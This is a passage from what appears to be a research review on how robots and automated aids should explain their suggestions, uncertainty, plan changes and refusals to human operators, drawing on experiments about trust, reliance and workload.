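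The trust scores would have misled a designer here. On a scale from 12 to 84, trust averaged 58.6 when RoboLeader gave only its suggestion, 54.4 when it added the reason, and 61.6 when it added both the reason and the report's age. Only the last two averages differed reliably. The group that trusted RoboLeader most accepted more than twice as many bad suggestions as the group that trusted it least.

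In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards along the proposed detour. Giving a reason now had little effect on how often people accepted bad suggestions, perhaps because they could see more of the situation. Telling people the report's age again seemed to make them complacent, as they performed worse and decided faster. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment.

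Predictions can also do harm. Bhaskara describes an earlier study by Wright and others in which participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, trying to save fuel and battery power. People who saw the reasons behind the route information used less fuel than people who saw only basic information. Those who also saw predictions of how each choice would affect resources for the whole mission used more fuel than those who saw reasons without predictions, but less than the basic group. Battery use did not differ.

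In the RoboLeader experiment, the harm came from a fact whose meaning the operator had to work out. These results don't mean that two kinds of information are always better than three. Adding "usually clears by noon" to "fog reported four hours ago" would do some of that work for the operator. None of these experiments tested such a message, so this is only a plausible fix.

### Generating reasons from the robot's planning model

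In most of these experiments, researchers designed the messages for a fixed set of scenarios. A working robot faces situations its designers did not write messages for, so it needs to generate its explanations from the calculation that produced its decision.

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill wrote sentence templates for robots that plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the robot cannot observe the world directly. The templates turn the contents of each of the model's six parts into plain English.

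| Part of the model | What it contains | Message it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (A) | What the robot can do or recommend | The doctor's office seems safe. |
| States (S) | Possible facts about the world, with the robot's beliefs about them | Confidence in this assessment is 67%. |
| Transitions (P) | How likely each outcome is after an action | The chance of injury without protective gear is 33%. |
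| Observations (Ω) | What the sensors have picked up | Sensors have detected traces of chemicals. |
| Observation model (O) | How often the sensors are right | The camera software misses armed gunmen 30% of the time. |
| Rewards (R) | How good or bad each outcome is | Protective gear will slow you down a little. |

The robot begins with a belief, b, which gives a probability to every possible state. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, it updates that belief:

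b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the robot takes a sensor reading, and the first term adjusts this for how well the state fits the reading. The symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The robot then calculates the expected reward of each available action and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

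In an invented example, a robot estimates a 30 percent chance that a building contains dangerous chemicals. Its sensor detects chemicals 80 percent of the time when they are present and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when they are not. If the sensor detects nothing, the chance of chemicals falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 9 percent.

Now suppose an injury loses 100 points, putting on protective gear loses 5, and the gear prevents all injuries. The expected loss from going in without gear is about 9 points, so the robot recommends the gear even though it is 91 percent confident that the building is safe. An operator who sees only the confidence figure will find the recommendation baffling. To understand it, they also need to know that the rewards make a small delay worth accepting to avoid a small chance of serious injury.

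Wang and colleagues tested two of the templates online, with 140 people in the final analysis. Each participant worked with one simulated robot on three missions, searching eight buildings per mission. The robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. The participant then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and restarted the mission.

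Some participants had a robot that was always right. Others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes failed to detect gunmen, so about one in six of its assessments was wrong. The robot gave its assessment alone, with a confidence level, or with a list of what each sensor had found.

When the robot was faulty, either kind of explanation helped participants a lot. They made correct decisions 72 percent of the time with no explanation, 92 percent with confidence levels and 87 percent with sensor findings, and completed 52, 97 and 94 percent of their missions, respectively. Following the faulty robot every time would have been right about 83 percent of the time, which is better than participants did without explanations. Participants with explanations beat that rate, so they must have been using the explanations to decide when to follow the robot.

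Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right, since participants had no errors to catch. Even with explanations, participants did not always follow its advice. They followed it 93 percent of the time with no explanation and 88 percent with confidence levels.

Average trust in the faulty robot was 4.3 out of 7 when it gave no explanation and 6.2 when it gave its confidence levels. The robot that was always right also scored 6.2 with confidence levels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot earned the extra trust because its explanations made it more useful. That is reasonable, but the questionnaire scores no longer showed which robot was faulty.

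Participants who saw confidence levels also reported understanding the robot's decision-making much better, although a percentage does not show how the robot reached its decision. They could choose well when to wear the gear, but they could not tell that the camera was the problem. Sensor findings are better for an operator who may have to repair the robot or work around a failed part. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer either type of information for someone who only has to decide whether to enter the building.

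Generated explanations are only as good as the model that produces them. The confidence levels in this experiment were useful because other sensors sometimes contradicted the faulty camera, which lowered the robot's confidence. If a robot has only a faulty camera and its model describes that camera as reliable, it will generate a confident, well-worded reason for a wrong decision.

### Confidence and ability

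In a larger experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, showing confidence levels did not help. For each of 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles. They had to weigh each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, along with conditions such as rain. An automated "Recommender" advised one of the vehicles and was right on 75 percent of missions. It was wrong when it missed a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect.

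Every participant completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The less transparent display showed how heavily the Recommender weighed each factor. The more transparent one also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, which conditions it had taken into account and how it had adjusted its scores. Participants could compare this information with the map to spot a condition the Recommender had missed. Tatasciore and colleagues included some harmless errors in missions where the advice was right, so that participants could not assume the advice was wrong whenever they found a mistake.

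For about half the participants, the Recommender also gave its confidence on each mission. The researchers explained during training that "highly confident" meant it was right 90 percent of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent.

The more transparent display raised correct acceptances from 86 to 91 percent, but correct rejections stayed almost the same, at 72 and 73 percent. Signal detection theory, a method for separating people's judgment from their general willingness to say yes, describes this with two numbers:

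d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of good advice that people accept, F is the share of bad advice that they accept, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling good advice from bad, and a more negative c means that they lean further toward agreeing. Putting the average rates into these formulas gives a d′ of 1.66 with the less transparent display and 1.95 with the more transparent one, while c moves from −0.25 to −0.36. (The averages of participants' individual d′ scores are somewhat higher, at 1.81 and 2.15.) With the more transparent display, participants were therefore better at telling good advice from bad and also more inclined to agree with the advice they got.

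This works out to about four more correct choices per 100 missions, nearly all from accepting good advice. That is worthwhile if the main problem is operators ignoring a useful system, but it helps little if the main danger is a rare, costly error, because participants still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice. They had chosen correctly 83 percent of the time when practicing without advice, about the same as with the less transparent display, so that display seems to have made them faster but no more accurate.

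With the more transparent display, participants decided about a second faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the Recommender a little more (2.6 versus 2.4 out of 5). But Tatasciore and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and others, published in 2021, more transparency made people more inclined to agree with the automation, less likely to reject bad advice and worse at telling good advice from bad.

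Telling participants how confident the Recommender was had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but it did affect how often they accepted its advice. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted 91 percent of its good advice and rejected 64 percent of its bad advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87 percent of the good advice and rejected 74 percent of the bad. Participants were therefore more likely to accept both good and bad advice when confidence was high, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out. The more transparent display did not change this, although the researchers had thought that low confidence might prompt people to examine the display more closely.

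One explanation is that the labels rarely gave participants a reason to change their decision. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right 60 percent of the time, so accepting it was still better than rejecting it without checking. In McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their aircraft, by contrast, low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time. Some pilots did the opposite of what it recommended, which was usually correct but meant rejecting the advice when it was right. Pilots who saw up-to-date confidence levels were less likely to follow bad advice than those who knew only the system's overall reliability.

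The participants who worked with the faulty scouting robot also had more to gain from confidence levels. Without an explanation, they had only the robot's "safe" or "dangerous" to judge by, while the students choosing vehicles could check the Recommender's advice themselves. The students also had up to 25 seconds to choose and no other task. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies have found benefits from graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, when people were busy with something else. A drone operator who is also talking to a rescue team might well find a confidence label more useful than these students did.

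Naming a specific uncertainty may work better than giving an overall level of confidence. An operator told "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows to consider the fog, which they couldn't learn from "somewhat confident." This would explain why uncertainty helped people reject bad plans in the experiment by Mercado and others, while confidence labels made no overall difference here. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and displays also differed. But in the scouting experiment, general confidence levels worked about as well as specific sensor findings.

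The choice between words and numbers has received less attention in this work. Bartlett and McCarley gave people an automated aid for judging whether an image had more blue or orange dots, and expressed its certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid. Wang and colleagues cite a study of medical decisions in which people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3," even though they said they preferred words.

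A system can also estimate its ability before the task begins. Gegoff and others told participants how reliable the automation would be before each block of missions. When participants expected low reliability, they tended to reject too much good advice. A more transparent display helped them accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad. When they expected high reliability, they tended to accept bad advice, and transparency did not help, possibly because they had stopped looking closely at the display. A statement such as "this drone finds 95 percent of people on open ground" may therefore make the operator less likely to notice when the drone misses someone.

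The effect of telling operators why a system might err depends on when they are told. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants, before they started, why an automated aid might make mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that this explanation served more or less as an excuse for the aid's errors. It could raise trust, but it did not help participants recognize which advice was wrong.

### What a review of 17 experiments favors

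The broadest survey of these questions is by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. They did not average the results because the studies reported their statistics too differently. They grouped the studies by what the operator had to do, and did not examine trust.

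In six studies, operators responded to a system's proposals. Transparency generally helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and none of the six found a change in workload. Operators responded more slowly in one study, faster in two and at the same speed in another. These six studies are the best support for including reasons, and van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that performance improves when a system presents a proposal and states the reasons for it. Only one of the six measured situation awareness. It found an improvement when researchers measured awareness by questioning operators about the situation, but not when operators rated their own awareness.

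In another five studies, where operators supervised automation and took over when necessary, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, often with less workload. Two experiments with drones support telling operators plainly what the system can and cannot currently do. In one message, participants read that they should control the drone's altitude and speed, but that the drone could still follow its flight path. Participants given this kind of information had better situation awareness and reported less workload. For the drone on the hillside, "Camera working; cannot hold altitude in this wind" may be more useful than an overall confidence score.

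Some of the most realistic evidence comes from licensed operators working in a simulated nuclear plant. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, spoken and visual messages about which equipment had failed and why improved situation awareness, but feedback that only described what the automation was doing did not. This favors explaining failures over only describing activity. In the first two of their three experiments, which showed automatic activity next to the relevant components, operators also responded faster and found the task less complex.

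In the third experiment, automation ran the whole plant and displayed its activities on separate screens. Operators detected fewer problems in the plant, and neither their situation awareness nor their workload improved. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens may have drawn attention away from the plant. By the same logic, the reason for the drone's detour probably belongs beside the drone on the map rather than in a separate log.

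In another supervision study, people monitored and controlled a moving robot. One version of the robot described what it saw and did, and another also described the expected result, such as avoiding a collision. The added information did not improve people's situation awareness, perhaps because they could already guess why a robot would steer around an obstacle.

In the other six studies, people monitored a system without having to intervene. Most of these studies found no clear benefit. In one study of the squad robot, people better understood its reasoning and what would happen next when the display included hazards, predictions and uncertainty. Eye tracking showed that people also looked at such displays for longer at a time, which suggests that the displays take more effort to read.

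Only two of the 17 studies found an increase in workload, and in one of them the researchers attributed it to the time spent reading the extra text. This suggests that modest additions to a display may not add much workload. However, 12 of the studies tested students or other people without relevant expertise, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. A study with 10 people could easily miss an increase.

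All 17 studies also made their displays more transparent by adding information. Their results can show that reasons improved on status alone, or that predictions did not improve on status and reasons together, but not how well status and predictions would work without reasons. That combination might suit an operator in a hurry. For the drone, the message would be "Leaving sector 4 for the eastern ridge. A fifth of the sector will stay unsearched until the next battery," which takes about five seconds to read. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested whether leaving out the reason in this way works.

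## Choosing when and how to say it

A drone that leaves its sector to look at a warm shape can explain the detour before or after making it, ask permission first, or explain only when asked. It can use speech or lights, and it can be curt or chatty. Experiments on these choices, many of them in driving simulators, suggest that giving a short reason a few seconds before acting is a good default. These experiments are better evidence of how people rate a machine than of how well they work with it.

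### Before or after the action

Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested timing most directly in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019). They put 32 people in a simulated "level 4" car, which does all the driving and never needs the person to take over. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes. On every drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes to avoid a stopped truck.

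| Drive | When the car spoke | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Never | None |
| Explanation before | 7 seconds before acting | "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." |
| Explanation after | Within 1 second after acting | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Permission | Before acting, and it acted only if the driver agreed | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

On a questionnaire after each drive, participants rated their trust in the car highest of the four drives when it explained its actions before acting. But when the researchers averaged the "before" and "after" drives, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and workload did not differ reliably between drives.

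Timing may also explain why earlier driving studies disagreed. Du and colleagues note that in the studies where explanations improved people's opinion of the car, the explanations came in advance. In a study by Körber and others, the car gave an explanation only after asking the driver to take over. Drivers felt they understood the system better, but their trust did not rise significantly. A likely reason is that an early explanation prepares people for the maneuver, while a late one comes after the car has already startled them.

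The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of timing. Each kind of drive had its own set of events, so some of the difference may come from the events themselves. An abruptly stopped truck is probably more alarming than a traffic report. The car also never did anything wrong, so higher trust was always appropriate. The results therefore don't show whether early explanations would also make people trust a car that drives badly. The researchers didn't measure driving performance, since participants did none of the driving.

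An early message gives an operator who can override the machine time to stop a mistake, an advantage this experiment didn't test. But at 65 mph, seven seconds' notice means announcing an action about 200 meters ahead, which a machine can do for a planned detour but rarely for emergency braking. Early messages also fail when the machine changes its plan after announcing it. Operators might then respond more slowly to announcements as a shift goes on, or stop looking up at all.

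When an action is too urgent to announce, explaining it afterwards is still useful and doesn't distract the operator during the maneuver. But if the explanation comes too late, operators will take control or recall the drone before they get it, even when the action was right.

Asking permission gives the operator the most control, but participants rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained its next move, and gave it lower trust ratings. Yet when they ranked all four drives by trust at the end of the session, they put the permission drive about as high as the one with early explanations. Du and colleagues suggest that people's own idea of trust may differ from the questionnaire's, which asked about qualities such as competence and predictability. Requests for permission can also become a formality, which shows when operators approve bad proposals as often as good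 ones.

### Announcing the action or the reason

When there is time for only a few words, the designer may have to choose between telling the operator what the machine is doing and telling them why. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested both kinds of message on 64 students driving a 12-kilometer simulated course. The car braked by itself to avoid collisions, and the students did the rest of the driving. Depending on their group, they heard "Car is braking," "Obstacle ahead," "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead," or nothing.

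The study did not measure trust directly. The closest measure was "machine acceptance," which combined ratings of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car seemed. Students who heard a reason scored about 0.55 standard deviations higher on this measure.

The researchers also recorded six aspects of driving: collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations, driving time and how often the car strayed over the edge of the road. Only the last differed between groups. Students who heard just "Car is braking" went over the edge 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues think announcing the action alone made students feel the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job.

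This explanation is plausible, but the result is rather fragile. Even if the messages made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of six independent measures would look significant. The finding that students felt worst after hearing both the action and the reason is also uncertain, because the paper states that higher scores mean better feelings but reports the highest score for the message it describes as the most unpleasant. Koo and colleagues blame information overload but did not measure workload.

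They recommend giving both the action and the reason when safety is critical, and only the reason otherwise. Including the reason fits the experiments on mixed fleets and RoboLeader, where reasons helped people catch bad advice. Drivers can also feel the car brake without the message "Car is braking", but the operator of a drone far up a hillside may not notice a turn unless the drone announces it.

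However the message is worded, an evaluator should check how well operators do the parts of the job that are not automated. If the message has made operators passive, the problem may show up there first, as it may have in these students' steering.

### Who controls the flow of information

A machine can give its reasons automatically or only when the operator asks. Giving them on request is appealing because operators know when they are busy and what they already understand.

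Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, compared these approaches in a study of 30 drivers. Their simulated car drove itself most of the time but asked the driver to take over in situations such as fog or construction. A small humanoid robot in the car gave the messages. On the first drive, the robot said what was happening and why. On the second, it said only what was happening, and drivers could say "more information" to hear why. Everything the robot said was accurate for half the drivers, but only 67 percent was accurate for the other half.

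Drivers' trust ratings did not depend on how accurate the robot was or on how it gave its reasons, but its accuracy did affect how quickly they took control. On average, drivers with the accurate robot took control 1.5 seconds after the request, compared with 2.5 seconds for those with the inaccurate one. At 65 mph, the difference is more than 25 meters of road. Whether the robot volunteered its reasons did not affect this delay.

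Drivers with the inaccurate robot reached a higher top speed after taking over if it had volunteered its reasons (about 56 mph versus 53). They complied with fewer requests than drivers with the accurate robot only when they had to ask for the reasons. Taylor and colleagues conclude that volunteered explanations may have hidden the robot's unreliability and encouraged overtrust.

That conclusion needs much stronger evidence. Across the whole experiment, drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests. It also isn't clear that drivers should have refused when the details were inaccurate, since the car seems to have really needed help. All the drivers had the robot that volunteered its reasons on their first drive, so practice may account for some of the differences between the two drives.

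Drivers did not often ask for more information, which may be the more useful result. Nine of the 30 never asked, and only three asked in more than four of the events. Some liked the sense of control that asking gave them, while others thought it dangerous to have to ask during a takeover. Drivers reported more effort when they had to ask, and 18 of the 30 preferred the robot that volunteered its reasons.

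In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave people an easier way to get more information. They used nearly the same task as the earlier experiment in which students chose between two unmanned vehicles with a Recommender's help, but this time its advice was right on 80 percent of missions. In the paper's first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. The researchers set the level of detail on 100 of them, half low and half high. On the other 50, students chose the level before seeing the advice. The fuller display appeared without delay or added clutter.

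Students chose it on only 39 percent of missions. Twelve never chose it, and four always did. Students overall chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, which seems sensible, but only slightly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40 percent versus 37).

Being able to choose the display did not help participants use the advice better. They accepted 91 percent of the good advice when they chose the display, 92 percent when they always got the fuller one and 88 percent when they always got the simpler one. Their ability to reject bad advice did not differ reliably. They also reported more workload in the block where they could choose, although that block was half as long.

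One problem with this experiment is that the fuller display did not help students tell good advice from bad even when the researchers imposed it, so choosing it could hardly have helped. The researchers suspected that mixing the two displays had kept students from learning to use the fuller one, so in a second experiment 88 new students used each display in a separate block of 50 missions. In a third block, students could switch to the fuller display at any time, and they did so on 43 percent of missions. Having the choice again did not reliably improve accuracy over either fixed display. But it no longer increased workload, and students trusted the Recommender slightly more than with the simple display, by 0.24 standard deviations.

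The researchers also combined the results of six experiments that used this task. On average, always showing the fuller display helped people accept good advice, decide faster and feel less burdened, but it did not help them reject bad advice. If there is room for the information, it is probably better to keep it on the screen than to hide it behind a button. This may not hold for spoken messages, which people cannot skim, or for experts, who may know better than students when they need more detail.

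The machine could also vary the amount of information by situation, without waiting for a request. In *Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022) gave 30 drivers spoken and visual messages about an incoming phone call and about speeding. They concluded that drivers need different amounts of information for different types of task, so a single setting may suit neither type.

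When a system gives information only on request, operators won't complain about messages they never saw, so an evaluator should log their requests and check whether they asked when the information would have changed their decision. When the system volunteers everything, failure is more likely to show up as operators talking over its messages, missing other calls, or agreeing with it just as often when its explanation is wrong.

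### Directive and nondirective style

Research on communication between people distinguishes a directive style, which is dominant and precise, from a nondirective one, which is friendly, tactful and attentive. In the cordon-and-search experiment by Wright and colleagues, the directive robot accepted participants' answers to its questions without comment, while the nondirective robot reviewed each answer and told the participant whether it agreed.

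Participants also had to watch the street for threats. A new pedestrian or vehicle arrived about every 10 seconds in light traffic and every 5 seconds in heavy traffic. In light traffic, the two groups took about the same time to identify a dangerous person (4.0 seconds with the nondirective robot and 4.2 with the directive one). In heavy traffic, the nondirective group took 6.0 seconds and the directive group took 4.0. The nondirective group also identified fewer of the dangerous people in heavy traffic (77 percent versus 86 percent), but with only 32 participants, a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

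Style had no measurable effect on trust. The researchers had expected people to trust a robot less if it could contradict them, but this did not happen.

The experiment is better evidence about the effect of an extra turn in the conversation than about tact. The nondirective robot gave feedback and sent the last message, so participants had to keep checking the message window. This extra turn could only take up time, because participants' answers had no effect on how the mission unfolded. In principle, though, it could catch an operator's mistake. A drone might reasonably reply "That heat source is moving; are you sure it's a rock?" when it has evidence against the operator's answer, and say nothing when it agrees.

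Asking operators whether a style is tiring may not reveal how much effort it takes. Eye tracking suggested that the nondirective robot demanded more mental work, but the people working with it did not report more. The directive group reported more physical demand. Wright and colleagues think the feedback made the nondirective group feel more competent, which masked the extra effort. Slower responses on the operator's other tasks during busy periods are a better sign of failure than a workload questionnaire alone.

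Preferences may also vary by culture. Wright and colleagues describe a study by Rau and others in which Chinese participants trusted a robot more, and were more likely to accept its suggestions, when it communicated implicitly. German participants were more likely to follow its suggestions when it communicated explicitly.

### Speech and lights in a busy team

An operator often works in an action team, whose members must coordinate under time pressure. Two experiments used a crash cart, a set of drawers holding emergency medical supplies, to test messages for such teams. A hidden person controlled the cart's voice and lights, and neither experiment measured trust, so the results are better evidence about the form of messages than about reliance on an autonomous machine.

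In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) recruited 84 people to treat a dummy patient in teams of three or four. Each team tried three carts. One used speech to direct people to supplies and flashing lights to remind them about medication, another swapped these roles, and the third gave no help. Participants reported the least workload with speech for supplies and lights for reminders, and they found this cart the most useful and the easiest to use.

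The result makes sense because hearing "Drawer 1" helps someone who is not looking at the cart, while a flash is enough to prompt a team that already knows what the reminder means. But lights go unnoticed if nobody is near or facing them, and speech adds to the noise in a loud room. Because the analysis treated the 84 people as independent even though teammates shared a session, the results probably look more certain than they are.

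Small changes in wording mattered in the pilot studies. At first the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1," and people rummaged through the drawers while they waited for it to finish speaking. The researchers cut the message to "Drawer 1" and put numbers on the drawers. They also dropped alert sounds because participants could not tell what the sounds meant.

*Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test of the cart at a training event with 115 health workers. Teams of nine or ten tried to resuscitate a simulated infant while actors playing relatives cried, shouted and interrupted. Each team had a cart that used speech to help them find supplies, one that used lights, or an ordinary cart. Participants reported less effort with speech than with lights or the ordinary cart.

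However, only 45 of the workload surveys came back, and a combined test of all the workload measures was not significant. Frustration was slightly higher with the robotic carts, though this could be chance. One possible cause is that participants asked for items that weren't in the cart, and the cart had no message to tell them so. One of the people controlling it suggested adding "That item is not in this crash cart."

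Neither experiment measured whether teams found supplies faster, which is the main reason to have such a cart. An evaluator could time each search and count how often people open the wrong drawer, start searching before the message ends or ask a teammate what a light means.

### Task talk and social talk

A robot seems to build more trust by talking about the task than by talking about other things. Ciocirlan, Agrigoroaie and Tapus (2019), in *Human-Robot Team*, had people play an online game with a robot that communicated about the task, about something else, or used no text or speech. Trust grew most over time when the robot communicated about the task. When the robot failed, people lost less trust in it if it used text and speech.

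A smaller loss of trust is good if the failure was a rare accident. If the robot is unreliable, the same effect means the operator takes longer to lower their trust as much as they should. The sign of this problem is that the operator keeps accepting a talkative robot's advice after several errors, when they would have stopped accepting a silent robot's advice.

A robot's manner can raise the same problem even when the robot doesn't speak. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied a robot's competence and its attentiveness to the person separately in an experiment with 80 people. Its subtitle describes the risk: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong." Competence also contributed to people's sense of collaboration, and half of those with a competent but inattentive robot said its competence strongly influenced that sense. When the robot was neither competent nor attentive,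 85 percent described a lack of cooperation.

Social expressiveness can also make errors more damaging. The evidence comes from a study in *Science Robotics*, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu and others, 2026). *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes how 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes made conversational mistakes. The researchers measured trust through people's choices and questionnaires, and also recorded brain activity and levels of the hormone oxytocin in saliva.

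In a study of the Pepper robot, expressive behavior made people more engaged but could make the robot's errors disproportionately damaging to trust. According to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, errors reduced trust and reliance whether or not the robot used social gestures. The extra penalty for the expressive robot is less certain because it came from exploratory results. People seemed to treat the expressive robot's mistakes more like a breach of trust by a person than a technical fault.

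Pepper is a conversation partner, so the result may not apply to a drone with a friendly voice. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about making a machine friendly when it will sometimes be wrong. An evaluator can compare a friendly version and a plain version that make the same errors. If operators rely more on the friendly version before its first error, and then stop using it even for tasks it does well, its friendliness has led them to trust it too much before the error and too little after it.

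## Explaining surprises, refusals and errors

Operators most need an explanation when a machine departs from the agreed plan, refuses a request or makes a mistake. Promptly explaining a change of plan can keep trust steady, and promptly explaining a refusal probably helps trust recover. After an error, messages meant to repair trust have little effect on average, and the operator mainly needs to know what failed and whether it will fail again.

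### What each event puts in doubt

A trust violation is an event that lowers trust, and trust repair is whatever the machine says or does to restore it. Researchers often sort violations by the part of trustworthiness they damage: ability (skill at the task), integrity (honesty and keeping to principles the operator accepts) or benevolence (concern for the operator's interests).

A change of plan makes a drone harder for its operator to understand. The drone may be right to turn toward a ridge, but an operator who cannot see why cannot tell the turn from a fault. A refusal makes the operator doubt the drone's integrity, because it seems able to help and does not, while an error makes the operator doubt its ability.

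Operators often can't tell a surprise, a refusal and an error apart until the machine reports what happened. A drone that doesn't come when called may be busy, broken or out of radio contact. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 people each searched a large room with two wheeled robots while the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. One participant took a lost connection for a refusal, complaining that the robot "didn't come to help us" and adding, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

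### A robot that leaves the planned route

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested what happens when a robot changes the plan with and without an explanation. In a simulated military mission, 82 people, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot to where a helicopter would drop supplies at a set time. On the way, they counted red and blue barrels, which stood for possible bombs. The researchers told them to keep strictly to the planned route, which crossed a river by bridge.

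A training mission went according to plan. In the next mission, the river had dried up, and the robot turned off the route to cross the riverbed, which participants could not yet see. The robot gave half of the participants spoken updates throughout both missions, and at the turn it told them, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." It was silent for the other half. Half of each group then learned that the team had arrived two minutes early, and the rest learned that it had run into quicksand and missed the helicopter.

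Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points: before and after the turn, and just before and just after the outcome. Trust stayed steady when the robot explained the turn and fell when it turned silently. The effect sizes in the table are η², the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors.

| Comparison | Average ratings | η² |
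|---|---|---|
| Messages or silence, all four ratings | 5.1 and 4.3 | 0.18 |
| Good or bad outcome, all four ratings | 5.0 and 4.4 | 0.09 |
| All participants over time | 5.1, 4.6, 4.6, 4.5 | 0.15 |
| Change over time in the gap between messages and silence | 1.2 after the turn, 1.0 before the outcome, 0.8 after it | 0.14 |
| Change over time in the gap between good and bad outcomes | 1.6 after the outcome | 0.28 |

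The overall difference between messages and silence converts to a d of about 0.9, far above the 0.1 to 0.4 that a designer should usually expect. The effect is large partly because an average of four ratings is less noisy than a single rating. The comparison also favored the messages, because the alternative was complete silence about a robot that seemed to be disobeying orders.

Routine updates did not raise trust during the training mission, when everything went as expected. Kox and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were responding to what the robot said at the turn, not just to its voice. That is reasonable, but the message both announced the new route and gave the reason for it, and the announcement alone ("Taking a different route") might have had some of the same effect.

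The messages did not measurably increase workload on the NASA-TLX, and participants counted the barrels equally well with and without them. Each mission included only four short messages, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of a robot that sends messages constantly.

A bad outcome lowered trust about equally, whether or not the robot had explained itself. A good outcome restored much of the trust that the silent robot had lost. After the outcome, trust in the robot that had explained itself and failed was not reliably lower than trust in the robot that had stayed silent and succeeded.

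The explanation was wrong for half the people who heard it, because the riverbed had not fully dried. They had no way to know this until the quicksand appeared, and until then their trust held up as well as the other half's. Participants had to stay close to the robot, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation would have stopped them from overriding a good decision or a bad one. Kox and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask permission before an unplanned action, or that the team should agree beforehand on when it may act alone.

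An explanation probably has to include the machine's reasoning. In the study *REX* (2024), a robot ran into conflicts during its tasks and corrected them by itself. People reported more trust and satisfaction when the robot gave the reasoning behind the conflict and the correction than when it named only the general type of conflict. For a drone, that favors "Turning back: headwind will drain the battery before sector 5" over "Turning back: energy problem."

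### A robot that declines to help

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied refusals with a firefighting game of about 20 minutes. Each of the 38 players searched a building with a robot. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come to a fire that needed them both. It told half the players, "I'm busy." It told the other half that it couldn't come right now because it had to "help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions it came back after 30 seconds.

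Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. Among players who heard the reason, average trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and had recovered to 7.89 by the end. Among those who heard "I'm busy," it fell from 8.11 to 4.26 and recovered only to 6.21, regaining about half of what was lost.

Giving a reason made little difference to trust at the moment of refusal, whereas explaining the detour prevented a fall in trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that players first reacted emotionally to the rejection and thought about the reason later. The player also needed something from this robot and didn't get it, which may have mattered too. An evaluator who measures trust only immediately after a refusal could wrongly conclude that the reason was useless.

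The best evidence that the reason had an effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, 7.89 and 6.21 (p = 0.026). The before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence because Webb and colleagues compared scores from the same people using the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for two independent groups. The test ignores how much each person changed, which usually makes a real change harder to detect.

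This matters most for the 20-question trust survey that players completed before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points when the robot said "I'm busy" (p = 0.047) and by 5.79 points when it gave the reason (p = 0.090). Webb and colleagues treat only the first fall as significant and count this in favor of the explanation. But the two falls differ by only about half a point, and a test suited to repeated scores might have found both significant, so the reason barely helped on the survey. Players' ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team, however, rose with the reason and fell without it, which fits the idea that refusals mainly threaten integrity.

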